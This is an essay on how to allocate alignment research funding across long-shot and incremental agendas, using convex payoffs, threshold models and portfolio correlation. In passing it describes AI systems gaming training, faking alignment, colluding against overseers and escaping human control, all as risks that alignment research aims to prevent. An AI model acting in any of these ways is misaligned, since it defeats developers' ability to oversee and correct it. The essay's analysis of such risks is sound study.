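# Convex payoffs and the case for long-shot alignment research agendas

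## The argument in outline and the field it addresses

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Nobody has yet shown that any method will work on a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task. Researchers are trying many approaches, and funders have to decide how much money to give each one.

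One view is that alignment research should put more effort into approaches that will probably fail. If a single working approach would solve most of the problem, one success could make up for a long run of failures, each of which costs some salaries and computing time. Such a payoff is *convex*, meaning that it rises faster and faster with progress, so a gamble on progress is worth more than getting the gamble's average amount of progress for certain. Researchers disagree about whether alignment has a convex payoff, and the argument also depends on several other premises.

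### What alignment researchers are trying to prevent

Developers shape a language model's behaviour in training by setting it tasks, scoring the results and adjusting the model towards whatever scored well. A model that pursues what the developers intended can earn the same scores as one that pursues a high score and avoids misconduct only where it expects a penalty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research, similarly says that people can see that a model behaves as if it had goals but struggle to understand or control what it is "trying" to do. Paul Christiano, who has returned to ARC as its executive director, warns in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that a powerful score-seeking model might eventually escape human control, since that would also be a way to cheat without a penalty.

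People disagree about how much current research bears on this danger. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, asserted that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. It did not count most work on making present models behave well, measuring what models can do or containing them, though its authors later called the title unnecessarily provocative. One long reply put the number of people doing direct alignment work at a few hundred, arguing that methods for supervising and understanding today's models will probably still matter for stronger ones.

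Researchers disagree partly about the target. Some want methods that hold at any level of capability. Others think it may be enough to align the earliest superintelligent systems, provided those systems have time to work out how to align their successors. The definition of alignment above covers both aims and also applies to present models.

### Research agendas

A *research agenda* is a line of work with its own account of the problem and of how its results would help solve it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts some 800 papers, posts and other links into about 70 agendas. For most of them it gives a "theory of change", a short chain of reasoning from the research to a safer outcome. The boundaries are loose. According to the review's *Methodology* page, shared methods, aims or collaborators can make an agenda. Some agendas have a coherent plan, but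 the very large effort labelled "iterative alignment", which means nudging models by optimising their output, has no leader.

Most of the agendas that matter for the argument are of three kinds:

- *Training and oversight of current models.* Researchers adjust a model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and build monitors to catch misconduct. They also look for ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided.
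- *Interpretability.* Researchers study the computation inside a model. Some try to reverse-engineer the whole mechanism, and others look for particular internal signals, such as signs of deception, that a monitor could use.
- *Theoretical work.* Researchers seek mathematical results about learning, agents and oversight that would apply to systems nobody has built yet. One aim is to prove that a training procedure becomes safe if it has enough data and training time.

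### Who pays for the work

AI companies pay for most of the work on current models, and the teams that train their products do much of it. A review by Arb Research put iterative alignment at more than 500 full-time equivalents (FTE, the work of one full-time employee), though it said the figure holds only "in some sense". It also estimated that dedicated safety teams made up less than 5 percent of staff at each of the five large companies it covered.

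Philanthropists fund much of the independent research. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of these funders, and its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Those sums cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, so the share for alignment is smaller. Other donors are also giving more. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest whose figures are often best guesses, projects $350 million in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in this area in 2025.

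The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs the Alignment Project, a much smaller programme that companies and foundations help fund. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants competed for the first 60 grants, and the winners include economists and physicists as well as machine-learning researchers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains the company's contribution by arguing that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe, and that outside researchers can pursue ideas that the leading companies do not.

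### Long shots, high variance and neglect

A *long shot* is an agenda that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it succeeded. The clearest example is ARC's. Its researchers want to find out mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does, use that explanation to predict how the network will behave in new situations, and then use the predictions to train it better. Christiano divides the plan into two bets. The first is that good explanations exist, which he thinks very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always managed to explain the surprising regularities they found. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than producing it was. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

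A *high-variance agenda* is one whose possible results are widely spread, whatever their average. Automating alignment research with AI systems is an example, because it might multiply the whole field's output or produce a mass of plausible findings whose errors nobody catches. Researchers from AISI and a smaller group, Timaeus, launched the nonprofit Resolution in 2026. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation going very well, but its founders are not confident that automation will work in time. A high-variance agenda need not be a long shot, so someone could think automation is much more likely than not to succeed and still consider it high-variance. For a fixed prize, a 50% chance of winning has a wider spread of outcomes than a 10% chance. Automation is also not neglected, since most of the AI industry funds research on using AI to align AI.

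A *neglected agenda* has few people or little money relative to its promise. Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment, had such an agenda when it began in August 2023. Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of how neural networks and similar models learn. Timaeus started with $143,000 from four people who made grants through the funding platform Manifund, a small budget that reflected how few funders were interested rather than the agenda's chances of success. It has since become part of Resolution, which now has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents this history as a success. The four grantmakers were right that the agenda was neglected, but this history does not yet show that the research will solve anything.

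### Expected value and marginal value

The *expected value* of an agenda is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose that success is worth 100 units and failure is worth nothing. A popular agenda with 200 researchers and a 60 percent chance of success has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60 units. A long-shot agenda with four researchers and a 5 percent chance has an expected value of 5 units. Someone who could keep only one of them should keep the popular one.

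A researcher choosing where to work needs to compare *marginal value* instead, which is what one more researcher or dollar adds given what everyone else is already doing. If a 201st researcher would raise the popular agenda's chance from 60 to 60.1 percent, that person adds 0.1 units. If a fifth researcher would raise the unlikely agenda's chance from 5 to 6 percent, the same person would add 1 unit there, ten times as much. But if the fifth researcher added only 0.05 percentage points, the popular agenda would be the better choice.

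Real estimates of this kind are rough. Christiano thinks that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fiftieth, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent, and that very few other uses of the same resources can compete with it.

### The premises and the objections to them

The case for long shots rests on five premises.

1. *The payoff comes mainly from one approach working.* Resolution's founders reason along these lines. They are assembling a set of bets, "all of which could fail", in the hope that any one success would give people much firmer grounds for trusting a superintelligence before anyone trains it. The objection is that safety may come from many partial measures working together, so that no single success decides the matter. Resolution's own plans leave room for this, since its founders also expect partial success in one area to fill gaps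 in another.

2. *The popular approaches may all fail.* Christiano sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he thinks they could well break down together. If very capable models learn to game their training however developers arrange it, every attempt to shape what they learn will fail. Monitoring fails once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when something points it out to them. Better detection would then reveal a problem that nobody knew how to fix. Defenders of *incremental work*, which improves existing methods on existing models step by step, can answer that the same estimate leaves a 70 to 80 percent chance that the methods do not break down. They also hope that each generation of aligned models will help with the next.

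3. *Researchers and funders drift towards safe and popular work.* In the view of Resolution's founders, safety research at the AI companies has mostly collapsed into "too few total bets". Christiano believes that the safety community undervalues ambitious theory. Both were recruiting when they wrote, which is a reason for some caution. Against them stands the recent behaviour of the largest funder. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with $52 million more that depends on hiring and computing needs, and only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also names a willingness to bet on neglected and "sometimes weird" topics as something the organisation wants to keep as it grows. And an approach may be popular simply because it is better.

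4. *People can tell some unlikely approaches from hopeless ones.* Christiano calls ARC's bet specific and falsifiable, and he sees a significant probability that, if it is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Sceptics doubt that anyone can make such judgements reliably. The 10 percent figure comes from the person who leads the project, and nobody can test a method on a superintelligence before one exists.

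5. *Backing unlikely approaches does little harm.* The obvious cost is people. Resolution's founders concede that experienced researchers are scarce and that their own hiring may worsen the shortage elsewhere. A second worry is that research meant for alignment could make AI more capable sooner. One of the researchers behind *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* had this concern about automated alignment research before joining, and joined on the best guess that Resolution would avoid work of that sort.

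If all five premises hold, more effort should go to long shots than goes to them now. This is a claim about where the next researcher or dollar should go, so most of the field could stay where it is. Christiano himself thinks that building scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with "a bit of effort" for fundamentally new methods. The conclusion also has different implications for funders and researchers. A foundation can practise *hits-based giving*, accepting many failed grants for a few very large successes, because it holds many grants at once. A researcher may spend years on a single agenda and have no other project to offset its failure.

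## When higher variance raises the chance of success

A risky plan can have a better chance of success than a safe one even if it does no better on average. Whether its chance is better or worse depends on the shape of the payoff, how much progress the safe plan would make, and whether there is time for more than one attempt.

### Convex payoffs

Write f(x) for the value of x units of progress. The payoff f is convex if, for any two amounts x and y and any λ between 0 and 1,

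f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y).

The left side is the value of receiving the average amount for certain. The right side is the average value of a gamble that yields x with probability λ and y otherwise. *Jensen's inequality*, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906, extends the comparison to gambles with any number of outcomes. If X is an uncertain amount of progress and E stands for expected value, then for a convex payoff

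E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]).

In words, the gamble is worth at least as much as its average result for certain.

Suppose the value of progress is its square. Five units for certain are worth 25, while a coin toss between 0 and 10 units, which also averages 5, is worth 50 on average. If the value is the square root of progress, the curve bends the other way (it is *concave*) and the certain five units are worth more, at 2.24 compared with an average of 1.58 for the coin toss. If value is proportional to progress, the two options are worth the same on average.

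A real gamble often has a lower average outcome than the safe option. Such a gamble is worth taking only if the payoff curve is convex enough to make up the difference. In the squared example, the better outcome of the coin toss could fall from 10 units to about 7.1 before the safe 5 units became preferable.

### A threshold for success

In alignment the payoff may look more like a step. Suppose that a project succeeds if its progress exceeds a threshold T and is worth nothing otherwise. Suppose also that its progress follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and spread s. (The spread is the standard deviation, and its square is the variance.) The chance of success is then

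P = Φ((m − T)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1 comes out below z.

Suppose a project's possible results are normally distributed and it succeeds if its result exceeds a threshold. If the mean is two units below the threshold and the standard deviation is one unit, the chance of success is 2.3 percent. Doubling the standard deviation raises that chance to 15.9 percent, because the threshold is then only one standard deviation above the mean. If the mean is instead one unit above the threshold, the same doubling lowers the chance of success from 84.1 to 69.1 percent, because more of the below-average results fall short of the threshold.

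| Mean compared with threshold | P when s = 1 | P when s = 2 | P when s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units below | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.6% |
| 2 units below | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 unit above | 84.1% | 69.1% | 59.9% |

Higher variance therefore raises the chance of success only when the average result falls short of what success requires. Even then, the chance stays below 50 percent, however large the spread. Higher variance also does little for a nearly hopeless project. If the mean is ten units short, doubling the spread from 1 to 2 raises the chance of success to only about 3 in 10 million.

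Biologists have found a similar pattern in animals looking for food. Yellow-eyed juncos, small birds, preferred a steady supply of seeds when they had energy to spare and a variable supply with the same average when they were short of it. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, later researchers refined this rule, arguing that risk makes no difference to an animal that is very far below or above what it needs.

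*Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) gives an example in which a team averages 12 points from ten shots whether it takes only two-point shots or only three-point shots. The variance is 9.6 with two-point shots and 21.6 with three-point shots. If the team needs at least 20 points, its chance of success is 0.6 percent with two-point shots and 5.5 percent with three-point shots. If it needs only 8 points, two-point shots are better, with a 94.5 percent chance compared with 83.3 percent.

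*Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) uses a version of the threshold formula to show that an underdog should even accept a lower average in return for enough extra variance. In one of its American football examples, a team can run for 3 yards with a 90 percent chance of success or throw a long pass for 50 yards with a 2 percent chance. The run gains 2.7 yards on average and the pass gains 1. A team that needs 20 yards in ten plays should run, which works 98.7 percent of the time, against 18.3 percent for long passes. But a team that needs 50 yards in five plays should pass, because five runs gain at most 15 yards, while five long passes give it a 9.6 percent chance.

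Skinner also points out that an underdog should want a short game, because luck averages out over a long one. Over N independent plays, the expected gap between two teams grows in proportion to N but the spread grows only in proportion to √N, so a hundred plays multiply the gap by 100 and the spread by 10. Luck also averages out in a research programme made up of many small, independent steps, but not in an agenda that depends on a single big idea. The programme's results are therefore more predictable, which helps if its expected total clears the threshold and hurts if it does not.

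### Whether alignment researchers should expect to fail

Some alignment researchers have applied this reasoning to their own field. *AI Safety via Luck*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, parodies it by proposing to hire lottery winners and give researchers lucky charms. The post exaggerates a serious argument, and its author credits the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger with a longer version. The argument is that people need to plan for worlds in which current research directions and their more promising successors fail, and that high-variance ideas look attractive in those worlds because a single rare success could solve the problem.

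The threshold model supports this argument if the field's average result falls short of what alignment requires. Someone who gives the field a 2.3 percent chance of success should accept a gamble that doubles the spread of its results from 1 to 2, even if the gamble lowers average progress by almost two units. But if they put the chance at 75 percent, they should refuse the same gamble, because it would cut that chance to about 63 percent even with no loss of average progress.

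Planning for worlds where current directions fail is also different from expecting them to fail. A decision to replace the safe plan has to count both the worlds where that plan fails and the worlds where the gamble would spoil a success. If people look only at the first group, any gamble seems worth taking. Variance also helps only if some possible results lie beyond the threshold. Hiring a lottery winner who knows nothing about alignment, one of the parody's jokes, lowers the average without creating any real chance of a breakthrough.

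In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues that luck could be enough to avoid an AI takeover and that every small improvement in alignment research, monitoring or security raises the odds. He disputes the common pessimistic premise that "We're screwed unless we get a miracle", which implies that almost nothing matters except buying time and supporting brilliant people with unexpected ideas. He puts the chance of avoiding a takeover above 10 percent even if the fields working on the problem stop growing and produce no surprising insights. Part of his case was that the best models of the time had received very little reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. He guessed correctly that this would change.

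In the threshold model, a small increase in spread raises the chance of success, P, by (T − m)/s times as much as an equal increase in the mean. If the field's mean lies two spreads below the threshold, increasing the spread helps twice as much as increasing the mean. At one spread below, where P is 15.9 percent, they help equally. When P is between 15.9 and 50 percent, extra spread still helps, but less than an equal increase in the mean. Above 50 percent, extra spread lowers P.

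These break points assume a bell curve and don't account for what it takes to raise the spread or the mean. Still, someone whose overall estimate is 10 percent has good reason to want both steady improvements and high-variance ideas. Karnofsky's 10 percent is a lower limit for an unfavourable scenario, and a higher overall estimate would strengthen the case for steady improvement. Much of the disagreement is about the field's chance of success on its present course, which nobody knows well.

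### The best of several attempts

The threshold model treats the field as one gamble. In practice, different groups try different approaches at the same time, and everyone may be able to use whichever works best.

Suppose the quality of each approach is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. On average, the best of two draws is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten is 1.54 above, and the best of twenty is 1.87 above. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, but for a fixed number of attempts, the expected gain over a single attempt is proportional to the standard deviation.

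When researchers can try several approaches and keep the best result, higher variance can make risky approaches the better choice even if they are worse on average. For example, suppose safe approaches have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while risky ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A single safe approach is one unit better on average. With three attempts of either kind, the best safe result is still slightly better on average, at 1.85 compared with 1.69. With ten attempts, the best risky result averages 3.08 and the best safe one 2.54. Higher variance helps here even when the average is already good, because researchers can discard the poor results.

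Researchers can discard poor results only if they can tell which ones are poor. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) describes data from a successful venture capital firm whose partners scored each start-up when they first invested in it. The scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with the start-ups' eventual performance. If researchers judged alignment methods no better than that, choosing the top-rated of ten would gain them about 0.15 standard deviations over choosing at random, instead of the 1.54 they would gain with perfect judgment. A finished method should be easier to judge than a new company, but researchers would still have to choose one before they could test any of them on a superintelligence.

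### Independent and linked attempts

The benefit of several attempts also depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If ten approaches each have a 5 percent chance of success and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1 percent.

If ten agendas each have a 5 percent chance of success and all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 5 percent. The average number of successes is 0.5, the same as if the agendas were independent, but the successes all arrive at once, and nine of them may be redundant.

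In most real cases, the approaches' chances of success are partly correlated. Suppose that ten approaches all rely on the same assumption, which has a 10 percent chance of being true, and that each approach has a 50 percent chance of working if the assumption is true. Each approach then has a 5 percent chance of working overall. The chance that at least one works is just under 10 percent, and adding more approaches that rely on the same assumption cannot raise it above 10 percent.

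Even a weak correlation between projects can make a portfolio more expensive. *Can Financial Engineering Cure Cancer?* (Fagnan, Fernandez and colleagues, 2013) considers a fund that invests in drug projects, each costing $200 million with a 5 percent chance of producing an approved drug. With 150 independent projects, which cost $30 billion, the fund has a 99.6 percent chance of at least two successes. If each pair of projects has a correlation of 10 percent, the fund needs 600 projects and $120 billion for the same chance.

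Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) simulated venture capital portfolios in *Beyond Picking Winners*, holding each deal's chance of success fixed. Correlation between deals left the expected outcome unchanged, but it made modest numbers of successes less likely and extreme results more likely. Investors may not mind some correlation, since they earn far more from ten winning companies than from one. If one working method is enough to solve alignment, researchers gain much less from having ten.

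An unlikely approach can therefore be valuable because it is different. Suppose that nine approaches will either all succeed or all fail, with a 5 percent chance of success. Adding a tenth that succeeds or fails with them leaves the total at 5 percent, while adding an independent approach with only a 1 percent chance raises it to 5.95 percent. An independent long shot can help even when success is already likely. If the main effort has a 75 percent chance, a long shot at 5 percent raises the total to 76.25 percent, provided that it does not take people whom the main effort needs. How far real alignment techniques share the same weaknesses is an empirical question.

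### Stopping early

Funders can improve a gamble by paying for it in stages. Suppose a research programme costs 10, has a 5 percent chance of success and is worth 150 if it succeeds. Its average return is 7.5, which is 2.5 less than it costs.

Now suppose that the first 1 of the 10 pays for a pilot study. Twenty percent of such programmes pass, including every programme that would eventually succeed, and the funder pays the remaining 9 only after a pass. The expected gain is

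0.05 × 150 − 1 − 0.20 × 9 = 4.7.

The programme is no more likely to succeed than before. The improvement of 7.2 comes entirely from not spending 9 on each of the 80 percent of programmes that fail the pilot.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf give a more extreme example. A start-up needs $11 million and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $1 billion, so funding it outright loses $1 million on average. An experiment could show one time in ten that the start-up has a 10 percent chance, and the rest of the time that it has none. After good news, the investment costs $11 million and is worth $100 million on average, a gain of $89 million. Since good news comes one time in ten, the experiment is worth up to $8.9 million, even though the start-up would still need the full $11 million afterward. If the experiment cost $5.5 million, the later investment could cost up to $45 million before the whole plan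 lost money on average.

A pilot's value depends on what it reveals as well as on its price. In the first example, a pilot that revealed nothing would waste 1, since spending another 9 for an average return of 7.5 would still be a mistake. An imperfect pilot that still passed 20 percent of programmes but wrongly stopped some future successes would pay for itself as long as it passed more than about 37 percent of those successes.

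Long shots gain more than safer projects from a good pilot. The 5 percent chance of 150 has the same average return as an even chance of 15, so at a cost of 10 both lose 2.5 on average. If a pilot costs 1 of the 10 and reveals the outcome perfectly, the long shot gains 6.05 on average and the safer project gains 2, because the long shot's funder avoids the remaining cost far more often. This favours ARC's bet, since Christiano thinks its researchers may well find out early if it is going to fail.

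Stopping early is harder in practice. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that investors may keep funding pet projects or want a reputation for being friendly to founders. They also argue that investors drift towards industries where experiments are cheap, regardless of where society most needs new ideas. Funders of alignment research could make the same mistake by favoring agendas they can test quickly over equally promising theories that nobody can test for years.

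### Low odds are not a merit

In each of these examples, a higher chance of success would be better if everything else stayed the same. Ten independent approaches with a 10 percent chance each would give a 65.1 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 40.1 percent at 5 percent each. If the programme with the pilot had a 6 percent chance of success and the same pass rate, its expected gain would rise from 4.7 to 6.2.

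*Funding Long Shots* (Hull, Lo and Stein, 2019) defines long shots as investments with a low probability of success, a long wait before any return, a large upfront cost and a very large payoff if they succeed. The payoff has to be large enough to make up for the first three, which are drawbacks. The forum essay *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* gives donors a simple test. If a successful grant does ten times as much good as the best safe option, at least one grant in ten has to succeed for the risky strategy to break even. If one in twenty succeeds, the donor does half as much good as by giving safely.

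That test treats a failed grant only as wasted money. One reader of the essay objected that failures can also do harm, for example by bringing dangerous AI sooner or intensifying competition between AI companies. Shareholders in a limited company can lose no more than they invested, however much damage the company does to other people. This limit on their losses helps make their payoff convex, but research that can do harm has no such limit. In the staged example, 15 percent of programmes pass the pilot and then fail. If each of those failures did harm worth more than about 31, the expected gain of 4.7 would disappear.

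## Whether one successful approach would be enough

If one working approach would solve most of the alignment problem, researchers could use it and disregard the approaches that failed. A single success is worth less if safety depends on every AI company taking care, or on many partial safeguards working together. Each view has defenders, and they can all be partly right, because finding a method and getting companies to use it are different problems.

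### Strong-link and weak-link problems

In April 2023 Adam Mastroianni, a psychologist then at Columbia Business School, published an essay dividing problems into two kinds, which the philosophy news site Daily Nous summarised in *What's So Bad About "Bad" Philosophy?* (2023). In a *weak-link problem*, such as food safety, the overall result depends on the worst part, since one poisonous product can kill people however good the rest of the food is. In a *strong-link problem*, such as music, the result depends on the best part, because listeners play the songs they love and ignore the others.

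Mastroianni argues that science is a strong-link problem. Chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, and astronomers gave up the idea that the Sun circles the Earth. Neither mistake holds anyone back today, and the better theories that replaced them are still in use. On this view, a lot of bad research is acceptable if the best research can't be had without it.

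The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *A Model of Strong-Link Science and Peer Review* that science is strong-link because its payoff is convex, meaning that impact rises ever faster with quality. Suppose ten projects have qualities from 1 to 10, and each extra point of quality doubles a project's impact. The best project then accounts for half of the total impact and the worst five for 3 percent, so cutting the worst five would barely change the total. But moving their money to new projects as good as the top five would nearly double it. Bad projects do little direct damage in this model, but they can use up money that better ones need.

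Some of Mastroianni's readers objected that bad research can do lasting harm. Their main example was Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism, which still puts parents off vaccines long after other scientists refuted it. Mastroianni replied that understanding the world is a strong-link problem, while making sure people believe the right things is a separate, weak-link problem.

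The objection is stronger in alignment than in most sciences. Mastroianni accepts that it can take longer than a human lifetime to find out which ideas are better. AI developers may not have that long. If they relied on a flawed method to align a superintelligence, they might get no chance to correct the mistake. Failed agendas are therefore harmless only if people recognise that they have failed before developers rely on them.

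Economists drew a similar distinction much earlier. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compared goods whose supply depends on the smallest contribution with goods whose supply depends on the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference with a city's defences. Attackers will climb a single wall of uneven height at its lowest point, but if there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

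When only the best contribution counts, everyone is tempted to leave the work to someone else, and Hirshleifer found that this makes undersupply worse than it is for an ordinary public good. Undersupply is milder when the smallest contribution counts, because nobody can rely on the others. But Varian shows that if effort is harder for some participants than for others, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more of them join, because its reliability depends on whoever finds effort hardest.

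### Finding a method that works at any level

Alignment looks like a strong-link problem when the task is to find a method. A method that kept working however capable AI became would be knowledge, which any number of developers could use at once. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, put fundamental advances in robustness and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) in this class. They suggest concentrating resources on such key technical challenges while making sure the solutions can spread.

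Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment, thinks that most agendas do not aim at the central difficulty, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point begin to carry over to many new domains at once, but that the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more children, but humans invented birth control once they were clever enough.

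Soares's test case is an AI that turns as much matter as possible into diamond. Diamond is far easier to define than honesty or human welfare, yet he thinks nobody knows how to build a system that would keep pursuing even this goal after its abilities increased sharply. He therefore objects that a proposal to train AI to be truthful assumes a solution to the problem it is supposed to solve. Other plans would train a second system to report what the first has learned, but he argues that the first may develop concepts the second cannot interpret, possibly just as its abilities increase sharply.

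In July 2022 Soares reviewed more than a dozen proposals and found only a few that addressed this difficulty. One was John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so that people could learn to recognise an alien mind's concepts. Soares doubted the hypothesis but thought its success would solve a large part of the problem. He also supported interpretability, though he thought its researchers were aiming too low. If two hundred people were pursuing "a hundred pretty-uncorrelated agendas" of this kind, he wrote, he would start to think the odds might be favourable, even while doubting each agenda. He was more afraid that people would die because nobody had tackled the problem than because it was too hard.

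This argument directly supports long shots, but it depends on the sharp left turn. Soares imagines critics, with intuitions like those of the alignment researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, replying that natural selection never tried to make humans care about having descendants, so developers who do try to shape an AI's goals may succeed with a little cleverness. Evidence may not settle the matter soon, because Soares does not expect much more warning than people already have. He also considers solving the sharp left turn problem necessary but not sufficient, so even in his view more work would remain after one success.

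Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the same institute, said in reply to a question that a textbook from the future might contain a single, fairly simple algorithm for aligning AI at every level of capability, but that people today will not discover it in time. He compared this to the slow switch from the sigmoid to the ReLU, two functions that determine how strongly an artificial neuron responds to its inputs. The ReLU is simpler and usually works better in large networks, yet researchers took decades to adopt it.

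One reader replied that good ideas arrive partly by luck, so an idea that takes decades on average still has perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance of arriving within a few years. For example, if an idea is equally likely to arrive at any moment and takes 30 years on average, it has a 15 percent chance of arriving within five years. Another reader answered that a clean algorithm would need several such ideas. If it needs three and they arrive independently, the chance that all three arrive within five years is about 0.4 percent. Yudkowsky's argument therefore counts more against agendas that need a chain of separate breakthroughs than against a single insight or a clumsy method that works well enough.

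### Getting every developer to use it

An alignment method that works protects nobody until developers use it. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave (2025), who leads the research nonprofit FAR.AI, told researchers that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model". He was thinking especially of misuse, since criminals will look for the most vulnerable model. He also noted that a growing number of developers in several countries are at or near the frontier. By Varian's reasoning, that growth makes a weakest-link system less reliable.

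Developers differ widely in how well they prepare for the worst outcomes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine of them. For existential safety, two received a D+, one a D and six an F. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic had the best overall score, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The index covers governance and transparency as well as technical work, so it is better evidence that precautions are uneven than of how safe each model is.

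If a working method exists and each of nine developers independently has a 95 percent chance of using it correctly, there is a 63 percent chance that all nine will. At 90 percent each, that chance falls to 39 percent.

Developers adopt some methods without any pressure. As Gleave pointed out, no law requires reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, but a company that didn't use it would have a worse product. He wants safety researchers to produce methods that are just as attractive. A method that makes models slower or less capable is harder to spread. Even a company that knows how to align a superintelligence may skip the work if it takes months and a rival is close behind. Blomquist and colleagues warn that countries may also keep safety advances to themselves when the same research makes AI more capable.

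The number of developers who need the method depends on the danger. To prevent misuse, everyone with a sufficiently powerful model has to take precautions. To prevent an AI takeover, it might be enough for the first developer of superintelligence to align it, if that system could then stop anyone else from building an unsafe one. Soares similarly says that an alliance of careful developers would still have to end the period of acute risk before outsiders caused a disaster. If no single system could stop unsafe development elsewhere, one careless developer might undo everyone else's success.

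### Several partial safeguards

Many developers do not expect any single method to be enough. They rely on *defence in depth*, using several protections so that one can fail without causing a disaster. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release. Safety engineers often compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes in every slice line up.

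In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) prefer defence in depth to the search for one extremely dependable technique. They doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. If ten techniques each failed 10 percent of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail only once in ten billion cases, but if their failures were perfectly correlated, ten techniques would be no safer than one.

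Safeguards that work for a while could make an eventual failure worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk on her hands lets her climb higher first, so it makes the fall worse. Partial safeguards would do the same if an AI system were certain to escape control eventually, became more powerful during the delay, and did more harm the more powerful it was. The argument is much weaker if failure is avoidable, or if people can use the delay to find something better. It is strongest against safeguards that reassure developers enough to keep going without making eventual failure any less likely.

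### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Several safeguards protect much better than one if they rarely fail together. Dung and Mai examined this by comparing seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the second, RLAIF, an AI gives the feedback according to written principles. In the third, weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty and alters those patterns. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process. Scientist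 AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

The seven conditions are:

- *Cost:* developers are unwilling or unable to accept what the technique costs, often in lost performance.
- *Capability:* AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- *Deception:* models begin pretending to be aligned early in training.
- *Collusion:* AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people.
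- *Spread:* training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- *Checking:* judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- *Generalisation:* a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

For each of the 49 pairs, Dung and Mai asked whether the technique would have a non-negligible chance of failing under the condition. They reasoned from published research and ran no experiments. In the table, "unclear" also covers three pairs on which their summary and discussion disagree.

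| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| RLAIF | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
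| Representation engineering | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Iterated amplification | fails | holds | unclear | unclear | holds | holds | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |

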